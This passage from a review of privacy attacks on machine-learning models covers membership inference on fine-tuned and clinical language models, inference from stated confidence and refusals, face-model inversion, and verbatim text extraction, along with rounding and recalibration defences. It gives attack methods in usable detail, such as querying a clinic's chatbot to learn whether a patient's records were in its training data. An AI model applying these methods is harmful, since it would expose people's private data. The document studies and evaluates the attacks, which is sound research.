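For the main experiments, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens and held out another 10,000 from the same source. They kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on separate validation text, so they did not overfit the models on purpose. The table compares EZ-MIA with the loss attack and with SPV-MIA, the best earlier method, which trains a reference model on text that the target generates:

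| Model and data | Loss attack, TPR at 1% FPR | SPV-MIA, TPR at 1% FPR | EZ-MIA, TPR at 1% FPR | EZ-MIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 4.1% | 17.5% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-2, AG News | 2.0% | 18.1% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-2, XSum news articles | 5.5% | 31.4% | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, AG News | 1.6% | 15.8% | 46.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, Wikipedia | 1.7% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 2.0% |

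Suppose 1% of the passages an attacker checks were in the training data. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, about 40% of the passages flagged at the looser threshold would actually be from the training data, and about 58% at the stricter one. EZ-MIA needs only one query to each model and no training, so an evaluation that used only the loss attack would have badly underestimated the risk.

The Llama-2 models in the table used LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added to them. On XSum, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA cut the TPR at 1% FPR from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2, and from 99.0% to 17.6% for Llama-2. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the method of fine-tuning matters more than the size of the model. But they used the same learning rate and number of passes for both methods, so some of the difference may arise because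 the LoRA models had learned less from the data. LoRA also doesn't guarantee privacy, given the 46.7% for AG News.

The attack's AUROC against a Qwen model fell from 0.870 to 0.724 when the number of training passages rose from 10,000 to 250,000. On the Enron collection of company emails, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.886 against one 8-billion-parameter model but identified only 3.3% of members at an FPR of 1%, where performance matters most. False positives were mostly short texts, averaging 94 tokens compared with 363 for non-members overall, so short emails are particularly bad candidates for this test.

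### Clinical language models

Hospitals have good reason to fine-tune models on patient records, and membership inference results for such models vary widely. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a model that answers questions about electronic health records. They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from its held-out data, all based on de-identified hospital records.

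The loss attack had an AUROC of 0.539, and Min-K%++ reached 0.549 at best. At a false positive rate of 1%, the loss attack identified 1.46% of members. If 1% of the pairs an attacker checked were members, only about 1.5% of the pairs flagged at that rate would be members.

An attacker is unlikely to know the exact wording of a training example, so Nemecek and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase the questions and answers. The attack worked just as well on the paraphrases, with an AUROC of 0.540 and a TPR of 1.59%. They take this to mean that a realistic attacker could exploit the leak. It could also mean that the training and held-out pairs differ slightly in subject or difficulty, which paraphrasing would preserve. Testing whether a classifier without access to the model can tell the pairs apart would help settle this.

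The low numbers don't show that Llemr is safe. Nemecek and colleagues, who describe the study as work in progress, didn't compare Llemr's probabilities with those of a reference model, although this comparison makes attacks on other fine-tuned models much stronger. They tested whether a particular question and answer was in the training data, but an insurer would want to know whether the patient was in it, and could combine evidence from many questions about the same person.

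Other medical models have leaked far more. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, fine-tuned small models on public clinical notes and on synthetic ones. Their attack, HT-MIA, takes the tokens that the fine-tuned model finds least likely and calculates the fraction that are more likely than they were in the base model. In the parrot example, the score for the two least likely words would be one half, because the probability of "parrot" rose and that of "neighbours'" fell.

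These are the results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuning data | Loss attack, TPR at 1% FPR | HT-MIA, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available clinical notes | 31.5% | 42.5% |
| Synthetic clinical notes | 2.3% | 8.2% |

Even the simple loss attack identified more than 20 times as many members on the first dataset as it did against Llemr. The difference in results must therefore depend on the model, the data and the amount of fine-tuning as well as the choice of attack. None of these studies separates the effects of the first three.

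Lu and colleagues placed a similar example before the text in question and measured how much the text's log-probability rose. It rose little for members, the texts used in fine-tuning, because the model had already learned most of what the example could add. On HealthcareMagic, a medical dataset, the attack's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.837 for Min-K%. On a dataset of news articles, it identified 51.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

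### Does calibration matter here?

A language model's token probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives a 20% probability turn out to be the next token one time in five. Calibration can hardly affect the attacks in *CheckMIABench* on ordinary pretraining text, because models give almost the same probabilities to text they were trained on as to text they weren't. Overconfidence could therefore hide little difference between the two, and better calibration would reveal little.

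Fine-tuned models do behave differently on the two groups, but the best attacks compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. This comparison comes close to measuring Zhu and colleagues' $\Delta$ for a particular text, and it doesn't depend on the model's ECE on new text.

The best test would measure both calibration and leakage before and after training that changes calibration. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and receives rewards for good ones, is an obvious candidate because it tends to make models more confident. No published study appears to have made both measurements, but two come close.

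In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers. They then tested whether attacks could distinguish those questions from the other half, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers. The loss attack's average AUROC was 0.755. After reinforcement learning on unrelated questions, it fell to 0.613, while the model became more confident and its probabilities for the two groups moved closer together.

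This resembles Hintersdorf and colleagues' finding that high confidence on examples outside the training data can hide the examples in it. The high confidence hid them mainly from simple attacks, as it did with image classifiers. An attack that used a reference model still had an AUROC of 0.801, down from 0.891. The model also kept most of the improvement in its benchmark scores, so it had not simply forgotten the questions.

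*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same model on mathematics problems, testing the loss attack on 64 problems used in training and 64 that were not. Fine-tuning on written solutions raised the attack's AUROC from 0.491 to 0.661 after one pass and to 0.908 after two. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with rewards based on the final answer and its format, left the AUROC at 0.494.

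The model's probabilities had nevertheless changed a great deal. Reinforcement learning increased the loss on the written solutions by 0.56 for members and by almost exactly the same amount for non-members. A change of that size probably affected the model's calibration, which Dai and colleagues didn't measure. Because both groups shared the change, it didn't help the loss attack tell them apart. Training did affect the model's accuracy differently in the two groups. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members, although with so few problems the size of that difference is very uncertain.

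If a developer changes only the temperature, an attacker who receives the full list of token probabilities can reverse the change, just as with an image classifier. Zare Zade and colleagues use temperature as part of an attack. The attacker rescales the returned probabilities with a temperature above 1 and uses the flatter probabilities as the reference, since they resemble those of a model that has learned less from its training data. A service can prevent an exact reversal by returning only the probability of each submitted token, because the calculation also needs the probabilities of all the other tokens at that position.

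## What a confidence stated in words can reveal

Attacks that use token probabilities don't work against a chatbot that returns only text. But anyone can ask the chatbot how sure it is of an answer. The confidence it states, called verbalized confidence, might be higher for facts in its training data.

### How a model produces the number

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used a typical procedure in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They asked a model a question and told it to give only the answer, then asked for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer was correct. Other researchers ask for the answer and the confidence together, or offer phrases instead of numbers. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

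The model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates the answer. Suppose it answers "Canberra" and adds "90%". The token probability of "Canberra" might be 97%, and no formula connects the two figures. The model wrote "90" because that was a likely continuation of the conversation. On another attempt it might write "95".

Stated confidence is often much too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that on difficult ten-choice questions, models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average token probability. Stated confidence may also hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

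That lack of variation limits an attacker. Suppose half the records tested are members and 90% of all replies contain the same number. The other 10% could make up at most a fifth of the replies for either members or non-members, so the attack advantage can't exceed 0.2.

Asking the same question several times and averaging the replies can produce a finer score if the replies vary. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that the standard deviation between repeated ratings of the same question averaged 0.021 in one test of Claude and 0.127 in another. In the second test, an average of 16 replies would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the service also returns token probabilities, the attacker can see how likely the model was to write each number without repeating the question.

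### When a stated number would reveal membership

A model that states higher confidence about its training data doesn't necessarily leak anything new. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall a fact correctly more often when it is frequent in their training data. The answer alone therefore already carries some evidence of exposure, which the gap attack uses. For the stated confidence $c$ to add to this evidence, it must be distributed differently for members and non-members that are equally easy and receive the same answer $a$:

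$$P(c \mid a, \text{member}) \ne P(c \mid a, \text{non-member})$$

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a chatbot on letters about its patients. An attacker knows that Anna and Ben both have blood group O positive, as do 40% of people in the area, and wants to know whether either is a patient. Only Anna is, and her letter was in the training data. The attacker asks the chatbot for each person's blood group and how likely its answer is to be right:

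| | Anna (member) | Ben (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | O positive | O positive |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 40% |

Both answers are right, so the gap attack labels both people as members. An attacker can tell the two apart by the chatbot's stated confidence, because the chatbot has memorised Anna's blood group and only guessed Ben's. That confidence is also well calibrated, since a guess of O positive is right 40% of the time. If the chatbot stated 95% for both people, it would mislead a doctor about Ben, and its confidence would not help the attacker distinguish him from Anna.

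The result would be different if stated confidence depended only on whether the answer was right. Suppose the chatbot is right about 90% of members and 60% of non-members, and states high confidence after 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. It would state high confidence for 86.5% of members and 61% of non-members, an advantage of 25.5 points. The gap attack would have an advantage of 30 points, and adding the stated confidence to it wouldn't help. But an attacker who doesn't know the right answers can't run the gap attack, and could use the stated confidence instead.

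A coarse scale makes it hard to reach a low false-positive rate with one question. Suppose the chatbot answers "Almost certain" for 60% of members and 5% of non-members. No stricter category exists, so the attacker can't separate those non-members from the members. If 1% of the people checked are members, only about 11% of those who get that answer would be members.

Asking about several facts could overcome this. The attacker could ask about three facts per person and flag only people for whom all three replies are "Almost certain". If the replies are independent, the TPR is 21.6% and the FPR is 0.0125%, and about 95% of the people flagged would be patients. But replies about the same person are unlikely to be independent, because a familiar-looking name could raise the stated confidence for all three facts.

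### What stated confidence tracks

Xia and Schoenegger use a method called TracVC to investigate which training documents influence the stated number. For each question, it retrieves ten documents that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the reply. The first ten might be about the prison at Alcatraz, while the second ten might only contain the word "confidence".

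TracVC then estimates each document's influence by comparing two gradients, one computed on the document and the other on the model's exchange about the question. The more closely they align, the greater the estimated influence. Comparing each document in the first set with each in the second gives 100 comparisons per question. The main result is the number of comparisons in which the content document had more influence, divided by the number in which the confidence document did:

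| Model | Ratio | Share of comparisons in which content had more influence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the largest model may imitate expressions of certainty instead of drawing on relevant content. If so, its stated confidence should reveal little about which facts it was trained on. But the evidence for imitation is weak. When they left the stated number out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed (0.75, 1.41 and 1.17). They take this as a sign of the method's robustness, but it also suggests that the ratios mostly reflect the question, answer and prompt, and are weak evidence of why the model stated 90% instead of 60%. TracVC also doesn't compare facts that were in the training data with similar facts that weren't.

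Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested more directly what changes a model's stated confidence. They gave five open models a question with an answer already filled in, and had the models write only the probability that it was correct. The models weren't told where the answer came from. On average, the correct answer received only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. The correct answer received less confidence than the wrong one in 22% of pairs, and the same confidence in 46%.

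When a model had originally answered a question wrongly, it was 4.4 points more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer, and about as confident in it as in the correct one. Kim and Kang suggest that the model may be agreeing with what it already believes rather than recognizing its own work. Either way, the result compares answers by which model produced them, so it doesn't show that stated confidence depends on whether a fact was in the training data.

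The wording of an answer affected the model's stated confidence more than whether the answer was right. Replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 11.4 points. The model itself also used the standard form much more often. An attacker who asks a chatbot to rate its confidence in a suspected fact could therefore mistake familiar wording for a memorised record. The wording might be familiar because the model was trained on that record, but it could equally be familiar from thousands of other texts.

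Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and dropped one with a disputed answer. The confidence each model stated with its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. These figures are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight.

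These AUROCs also measure how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not training members from non-members. Trivia answers tend to appear in many public texts, so the models probably encountered the relevant facts in training whether they answered correctly or not. A high AUROC on such questions shows that stated confidence can carry useful information, but not that it could distinguish Anna from Ben.

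Meyer and colleagues also kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words. One version asked for a percentage, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. An attacker would need to use the same wording for every query, including those to any reference model. Changing the prompt can also affect token probabilities. In Kim and Kang's experiments, it raised the average token probability of the same answers from 15% to 73%.

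Stated confidence may also contain information that token probabilities lack. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or decline to give one than of whether the answer was right. After Kumaran removed the part that calibrated token probabilities could explain, the rest still predicted the model's decision but barely predicted correctness. Nobody seems to have checked whether this remainder differs between texts the model was trained on and texts it wasn't. If it does, hiding token probabilities wouldn't stop stated confidence from revealing training data.

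Training can make a model's confidence more informative. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found a correlation of 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy before training. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers then used a simple classifier to read the confidence from the model's internal activations instead of asking for it in words. Teaching chatbots to state such estimates would help users, but might also create differences like the one between Anna and Ben.

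### What a refusal to guess reveals

A model that either answers or replies "I don't know" reports confidence on a two-level scale. An attacker can label a person a member whenever the model answers a question about them. If the model answers 70% of questions about members and 10% of questions about non-members, the attack's advantage is 0.6, but its false positive rate is 10%, and the attacker has no threshold to adjust to lower it. If the model always answers, the attack labels everyone a member and its advantage is zero.

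Refusals depend on how familiar a name is. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that refusal rates were high for little-known names and near zero for famous ones. Some models, however, never refused and wrote a confident-looking biography for everyone. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found part of the mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Strengthening an internal signal for unfamiliar names made the model refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player.

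Familiarity is an imperfect sign of membership in the training data. A model may refuse to answer about a person who appears there once, and answer about someone who merely has a common name. It may also refuse for reasons unrelated to familiarity. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of refusals, includes those meant to prevent harm. If a chatbot declines to discuss anyone's medical history, its refusals don't show whose records it was trained on.

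Refusals are more informative when a system must consult particular documents. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attack on chatbots that search a collection of documents before answering and reply "I don't know" if they find nothing relevant. The attacker asks questions about a document and counts each refusal as evidence that the document isn't in the collection. This reveals what the chatbot can look up rather than what the model was trained on.

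The closest measurement for training data comes from research on unlearning, which alters a model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) used models trained on questions and answers about fictitious authors. One unlearning method taught the models to prefer replies like "I don't know" for the authors to be deleted. The researchers then scored replies about the deleted authors and about newly invented ones for signs of refusal, such as negative words, and compared the two groups.

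The refusals could be used to identify the deleted authors with an AUROC of 0.61 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.73 for 3 billion and 0.88 for 8 billion. Asking a company to delete your records could therefore make it easier for others to tell that the company once held them. To prevent this, Tiwary and colleagues have the original model draft a reply, reject drafts that contain deleted content, and try again with the rejected words blocked. The user may then receive a fluent but invented answer when "I don't know" would have been more honest.

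Before unlearning, the same refusal score was no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.5) at telling the authors later deleted from the newly invented ones, even though the models had trained only on the first group. Refusals therefore didn't reveal ordinary membership in this test. That may be because the models had learned to answer every question about an author, and the score is too crude to detect subtler doubt.

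### The missing test

The confidence a model states in words could plausibly reveal whether an example was in its training data, but no published study appears to have tested whether that confidence differs between members and equally easy non-members.

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, come close to this by testing whether generated text reveals that a person was in the training data. They gave a model a person's name and up to 20 related names as clues, asked repeatedly who the person was, and measured how similar the answers were. The AUROC reached 0.97, and the best version of the test identified 72.5% of the people in the training data at a false positive rate of 1%.

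But the comparison was uneven. The clues for each member came from one Wikipedia article, whereas Zhu and Yang made each non-member by joining parts of two names and took its clues from 20 unrelated articles. Coherent clues could produce more consistent answers even if the model had never trained on the article. The evaluation also used only 200 non-members, so an FPR of 1% means two false alarms.

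Researchers could test stated confidence more fairly by using invented people. They could fine-tune a model on facts about a random half of them, then ask it for facts about everyone that are easy to guess, such as blood groups. They would compare the model's stated confidence between the two halves only where it gave the same answer, after subtracting the confidence that the base model states for that answer. Repeating the test with several wordings would show whether any difference was large enough to persist when the prompt changed.

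## From confidence scores to recovered data

Membership inference tests a record the attacker already has, but two other kinds of attack use a model's confidence to recover data the attacker lacks. Model inversion reconstructs the typical features of a class, such as one person's face. Training data extraction recovers individual records, such as a verbatim passage of text.

Shokri and colleagues warned against confusing membership inference with model inversion. Membership inference can reveal that a photograph was in the training data without revealing what the photograph shows, and inversion can produce a good likeness that matches none of the training photographs. The harm from inversion depends on what the classes represent. Inverting a dog-breed classifier shows what a typical husky looks like, which harms nobody. In face recognition, each class is one person, so the typical features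 of a class are personal data.

### Searching for the input the model is surest about

The first model inversion attack, in 2014, targeted a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker knew a patient's dose and most of the model's other inputs, but not a genetic marker. The attacker tried each possible value of the marker and kept the one that best explained the dose, allowing for how common each value was. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) found that this method worked poorly on some other models and improved it by using the models' confidence information.

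One target was a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions. It was trained on a survey about how people like their steak, which also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The published tree included the number of training records on each branch, and these counts determine the tree's confidence. Using the counts and most of a person's other answers, the attack identified about 12 people, 21% of those who had admitted cheating, with no false positives. On a larger survey that asked about watching pornography, it again had no false positives but identified only 0.7% of those who had said yes.

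The attack exploited more than a general link between steak and infidelity. When Fredrikson and colleagues retrained trees on half of the data, the attack's predictions that someone had cheated were much more reliable for people in that half than for everyone else.

Faces needed a different method, because nobody can try every possible image. The attacker knows only a person's name and searches for the image $x$ to which the model gives the highest probability for that name:

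$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \; p_{\text{name}}(x)$$

The search starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's confidence. Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on three small networks that had learned to recognise 40 people from seven photographs each. They showed each reconstruction to online workers, who had to pick the person from five photographs or say that none of them matched. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The photographs of the target came from outside the training data, so the attack recovered a recognisable likeness rather than a particular training picture.

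An attacker who receives only confidence scores must estimate each pixel's effect by changing that pixel slightly and querying the model again. This took about a minute for the simplest network, but would have taken 50 to 80 days for either of the other two.

Rounding interferes with these estimates. If a tiny change to a pixel raises the confidence from 61.2% to 61.3%, a service that rounds to the nearest 5% returns 60% both times, and the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded scores to the nearest 5%, the attack on the simplest network no longer produced a recognisable face, and when they rounded to the nearest 10%, it produced no image at all.

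"Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures" concluded that a service could round its confidence scores to resist reconstruction and still return useful ones. But the paper tested rounding on only one model and didn't adapt the attack to it, for example by making larger changes to the input whose effects would survive rounding. Later researchers built inversion attacks that need only the predicted label, which rounding the scores can't stop.

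### Why modern attacks use generated faces

The 2015 method doesn't work well on larger networks. *SoK* (2025), a review of reconstruction attacks, tested it on an 18-layer network trained on handwritten digits. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the reconstructions scored at most 0.055. A search over individual pixels tends to find adversarial examples, images that look nothing like the target but still receive high confidence.

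*The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that searches only among images a generator can produce. The attacker takes a generator trained on public photographs of faces and adjusts its input until the target model confidently classifies the resulting image as the chosen person. Every candidate then looks like a face, though not necessarily the right one.

High confidence is still an unreliable sign of success. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that confidence rose steadily during these searches, but the model's guidance did not point any more closely towards realistic images.

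### Does calibration make inversion easier?

Struppek and colleagues' work on label smoothing looks like a direct test, because developers often use smoothing to improve calibration. They attacked 152-layer networks trained on two collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub (530 people) and CelebA (1,000 people). In the table, attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate network identifies as the intended person, and calibration error is a variant of ECE that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

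| Data and training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, standard | 94.9% | 6.2 points | 94.3% |
| FaceScrub, label smoothing | 97.4% | 19.4 points | 95.2% |
| FaceScrub, negative smoothing | 91.5% | 14.7 points | 14.3% |
| CelebA, standard | 87.1% | 9.0 points | 81.8% |
| CelebA, label smoothing | 95.1% | 45.5 points | 92.9% |
| CelebA, negative smoothing | 83.6% | 21.8 points | 26.4% |

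Ordinary smoothing helped the attack but made calibration worse. A model that is right 95% of the time can be only slightly overconfident on average, so most of the calibration error on CelebA must be underconfidence. Negative smoothing hindered the attack and also made calibration worse, by encouraging overconfidence. The experiment therefore shows that smoothing affects inversion, but not that better calibration makes inversion easier.

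Struppek and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other architectures. Ordinary smoothing improved calibration in only one of the six cases, where calibration error fell from 18.7 to 4.5 points. Attack accuracy there fell from 96.1% to 94.9%, a difference too small to interpret because they ran only one attack on each model.

A small example with points on a plane suggests a better explanation. Struppek and colleagues trained networks to sort the points into three classes, then searched for a point that each network would assign to a chosen class with more than 95% confidence. The standard network was confident almost everywhere, so the search stopped 3.23 units from the nearest training point. The smoothed network was confident only near its training data, so the search took four times as many steps but ended 0.65 units away. With negative smoothing, the search stopped after 53 steps,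 far from the data.

The attack therefore depends on which inputs the model is confident about. Hintersdorf and colleagues similarly argue that overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs hides the training data. But smoothing also raised test accuracy, by 8 points on CelebA, and a model that recognises people better may reveal more about their faces.

Negative smoothing worked mainly by disrupting the search. When Struppek and colleagues started from the same generated faces, attack accuracy was 83.3% with guidance from the standard FaceScrub network and 17.1% with guidance from the negatively smoothed one. With the second network, the search kept changing direction, so a better search might still find the faces.

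### Where model inversion stands now

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the quantity a model inversion attack maximises and made its steps ten times larger. Against negative smoothing, attack accuracy rose from 10.5% to 69.2% on FaceScrub but only from 34.0% to 35.9% on CelebA. The changes helped in 25 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, including undefended FaceScrub networks, where accuracy rose from 82.3% to 96.9%.

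Much of the apparent protection on FaceScrub was therefore due to the weakness of the older attack. These attacks require the model's weights and a suitable face generator, so the results apply most directly to models that anyone can download.

Attack accuracy is also a questionable measure, because the network that evaluates the reconstructions can make the same mistakes as the target model. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected reconstructions that didn't look like the intended person. On FaceScrub, the usual evaluation network still classified 89% of them as that person. When real photographs were randomly labelled with someone else's name, it matched only 0.9% of them to that name.

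The judge can also err in the other direction. Smith and colleagues rescored the same reconstructions with a second network trained to resist adversarial examples. The measured accuracy fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for an undefended FaceScrub model, but rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for a target that had also been trained to resist adversarial examples.

Struppek and colleagues' main finding doesn't depend entirely on the usual evaluation model. They also trained new classifiers on the FaceScrub reconstructions alone and tested them on the real training photographs. These classifiers correctly classified 61.2% of the photographs when the reconstructions came from the standard network, compared with 71.0% for networks trained with ordinary label smoothing and 16.5% for those trained with negative label smoothing.

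Smith and colleagues attribute differences in leakage to a model's robustness (its resistance to adversarial examples) rather than its calibration. Robust models rely more on visible features such as the shape of the eyes and nose, which an attacker can reconstruct. A formula based on accuracy and robustness, fitted to a few kinds of model, predicted leakage reasonably well for other kinds.

### Recovering text word for word

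To recover training text from a language model, an attacker can generate many passages and use their token probabilities to rank them by how likely the model is to have memorised them. As with membership inference, this works better when the attacker compares the probabilities with another model's. The attacker can also use the probabilities during generation to choose the next token.

The simplest way to generate text is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. It can miss a memorised passage because a single token ranks second. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) introduced a measure of such near misses called $k/n$-correction. Chen and Shokri give the model the start of a training passage and check its predictions for the last $n$ tokens, supplying the true text before each one. Here, $k$ is the number of those tokens that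 aren't the model's top prediction.

Suppose the training data contains "The code for the side gate is 4719", with each digit as one token. If the model's top predictions for the digits are 4, 7, 0 and 9, then $k$ is 1 and $n$ is 4. Greedy decoding writes 470 and may never return to the correct sequence, although the model has nearly memorised the code.

Chen and Shokri's method, Membership Decoding, tries to correct such errors. At each step it compares the target model's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens with those from a much smaller model, which has probably memorised less. If the target model assigns 45% to "0" and 40% to "1", while the small model assigns them 30% and 10%, the comparison favours "1". The method applies a membership inference attack to every token as the target model generates text.

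They tested it on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using 1,000 training passages from each of seven sources and trying to recover the last ten tokens:

| $k$ | Share of passages | Recovered by greedy decoding | Recovered by Membership Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 0% | 0.2% |

The greedy results follow from the definition of $k$. Membership Decoding recovered some endings that greedy decoding can't, but it also got some wrong that greedy decoding gets right. Multiplying the averages suggests that it gained less than 1% of all passages and lost slightly more than 1%, so an attacker would do better to run both methods. The attacker also needs the preceding text, which was more than 100 tokens long in these tests.

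The measure doesn't separate memorisation from predictability. Chen and Shokri describe the 89.5% of passages with at least one error as partially memorised, but these include passages where the model got most of the tokens wrong. Perfect scores ($k = 0$) were most common in code from GitHub, at more than 40% of passages. Some of that code may be so repetitive that a model could complete it without having trained on it. Measuring $k$ on similar text from outside the training data would show how much of the model's accuracy comes from memorisation.

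Temperature scaling can't change $k$, which depends only on which token ranks first. A developer could therefore use it to improve the calibration of a model's token probabilities without changing which passages greedy decoding reproduces.

### Completing text that filters had removed

If a model completes a long passage word for word, it is tempting to conclude that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by removing such passages and training again:

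1. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half.
3. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues searched the data for a random sample of these passages and each time found near-duplicates that the exact-match filter had missed. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share completed fell to about 1%. The remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

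In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on heavily altered copies of recent texts, including a news article and a blog post. Some copies had random tokens in place of the original ones, and others had randomly changed capitalization. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original, but several models learned to reproduce the original text, and larger models generally did better.

A confident completion doesn't prove that a particular document was in the training data. The model may have learned the text from a near-copy, pieced it together from fragments or continued a pattern. If the output contains someone's private details, they are exposed in any of these cases. Deleting the original document and retraining the model may not stop it from repeating those details if a slightly different copy remains in the training data.

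## Rounding, hiding or distorting the confidence score

Membership inference and reconstruction both use a model's output, so a service can try to weaken them by changing that output instead of retraining the model. It might return less information by rounding the scores, or by giving only the highest few or only the label. It might also return false scores, by adding noise or altering them to mislead an attacker. HAMP is an extreme example of this, since it returns the scores from a random input. The distinction matters to users because a less precise score can still be accurate.

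### Coarse confidence can stay calibrated

Ordinary rounding keeps whatever errors the scores contain. If a model reports 99% for answers that are right 90% of the time, rounding to the nearest 10% turns the 99% into 100%, which is slightly worse. A service can do better by sorting answers into a few groups by their raw confidence, measuring each group's accuracy on new labelled records, and reporting that accuracy as the confidence. Here is an invented example with three groups:

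| Raw confidence | Average raw confidence | Share of new records | Accuracy on new records (the confidence now reported) | Share of training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 99% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% to 95% | 85% | 30% | 70% | 8% |
| Below 70% | 55% | 20% | 45% | 2% |

The raw scores have an ECE of 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 11 points. The three reported values have an ECE of zero on these records, and their ECE should stay close to zero on other new records from the same source. The service now returns far less detail, but users can place more trust in the confidence it reports.

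The coarse score loses some sharpness. Suppose a finer score, equally well calibrated, would have split each group in half, with accuracies of 96% and 84% in the top group, 78% and 62% in the middle one, and 57% and 33% in the bottom one. The standard deviation of the finer score would be 19.1 points, compared with 17.3 for the coarse one. The loss is small on average but could matter a lot to someone who accepts only answers with at least a 95% chance of being right. This person could accept a quarter of all answers using the finer score but none using the coarse one.

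An attacker can still gain an advantage of 40 percentage points by labelling every record in the top group a member, which catches 90% of members and falsely flags 50% of non-members. This simple attack can't reliably identify any individual as a member because the attacker has no stricter threshold to choose, but a fixed threshold on the exact scores was already bad at that.

LiRA can still work well without the exact score. In the earlier example, the target gave a record 98% confidence, and the log-odds centred on 4 for shadow models trained with the record and on 1 for the others. The exact score gave a likelihood ratio of about 65. If the attacker learns only that the confidence is above 95%, the ratio is about 33, because 85% of the shadow models trained with the record would exceed that level, compared with 2.6% of the others. For an attacker who initially considers membership and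 non-membership equally likely, the probability of membership falls from 98.5% to 97%. However, with a single query, the attacker can no longer get the false-positive rate for this record below 2.6%.

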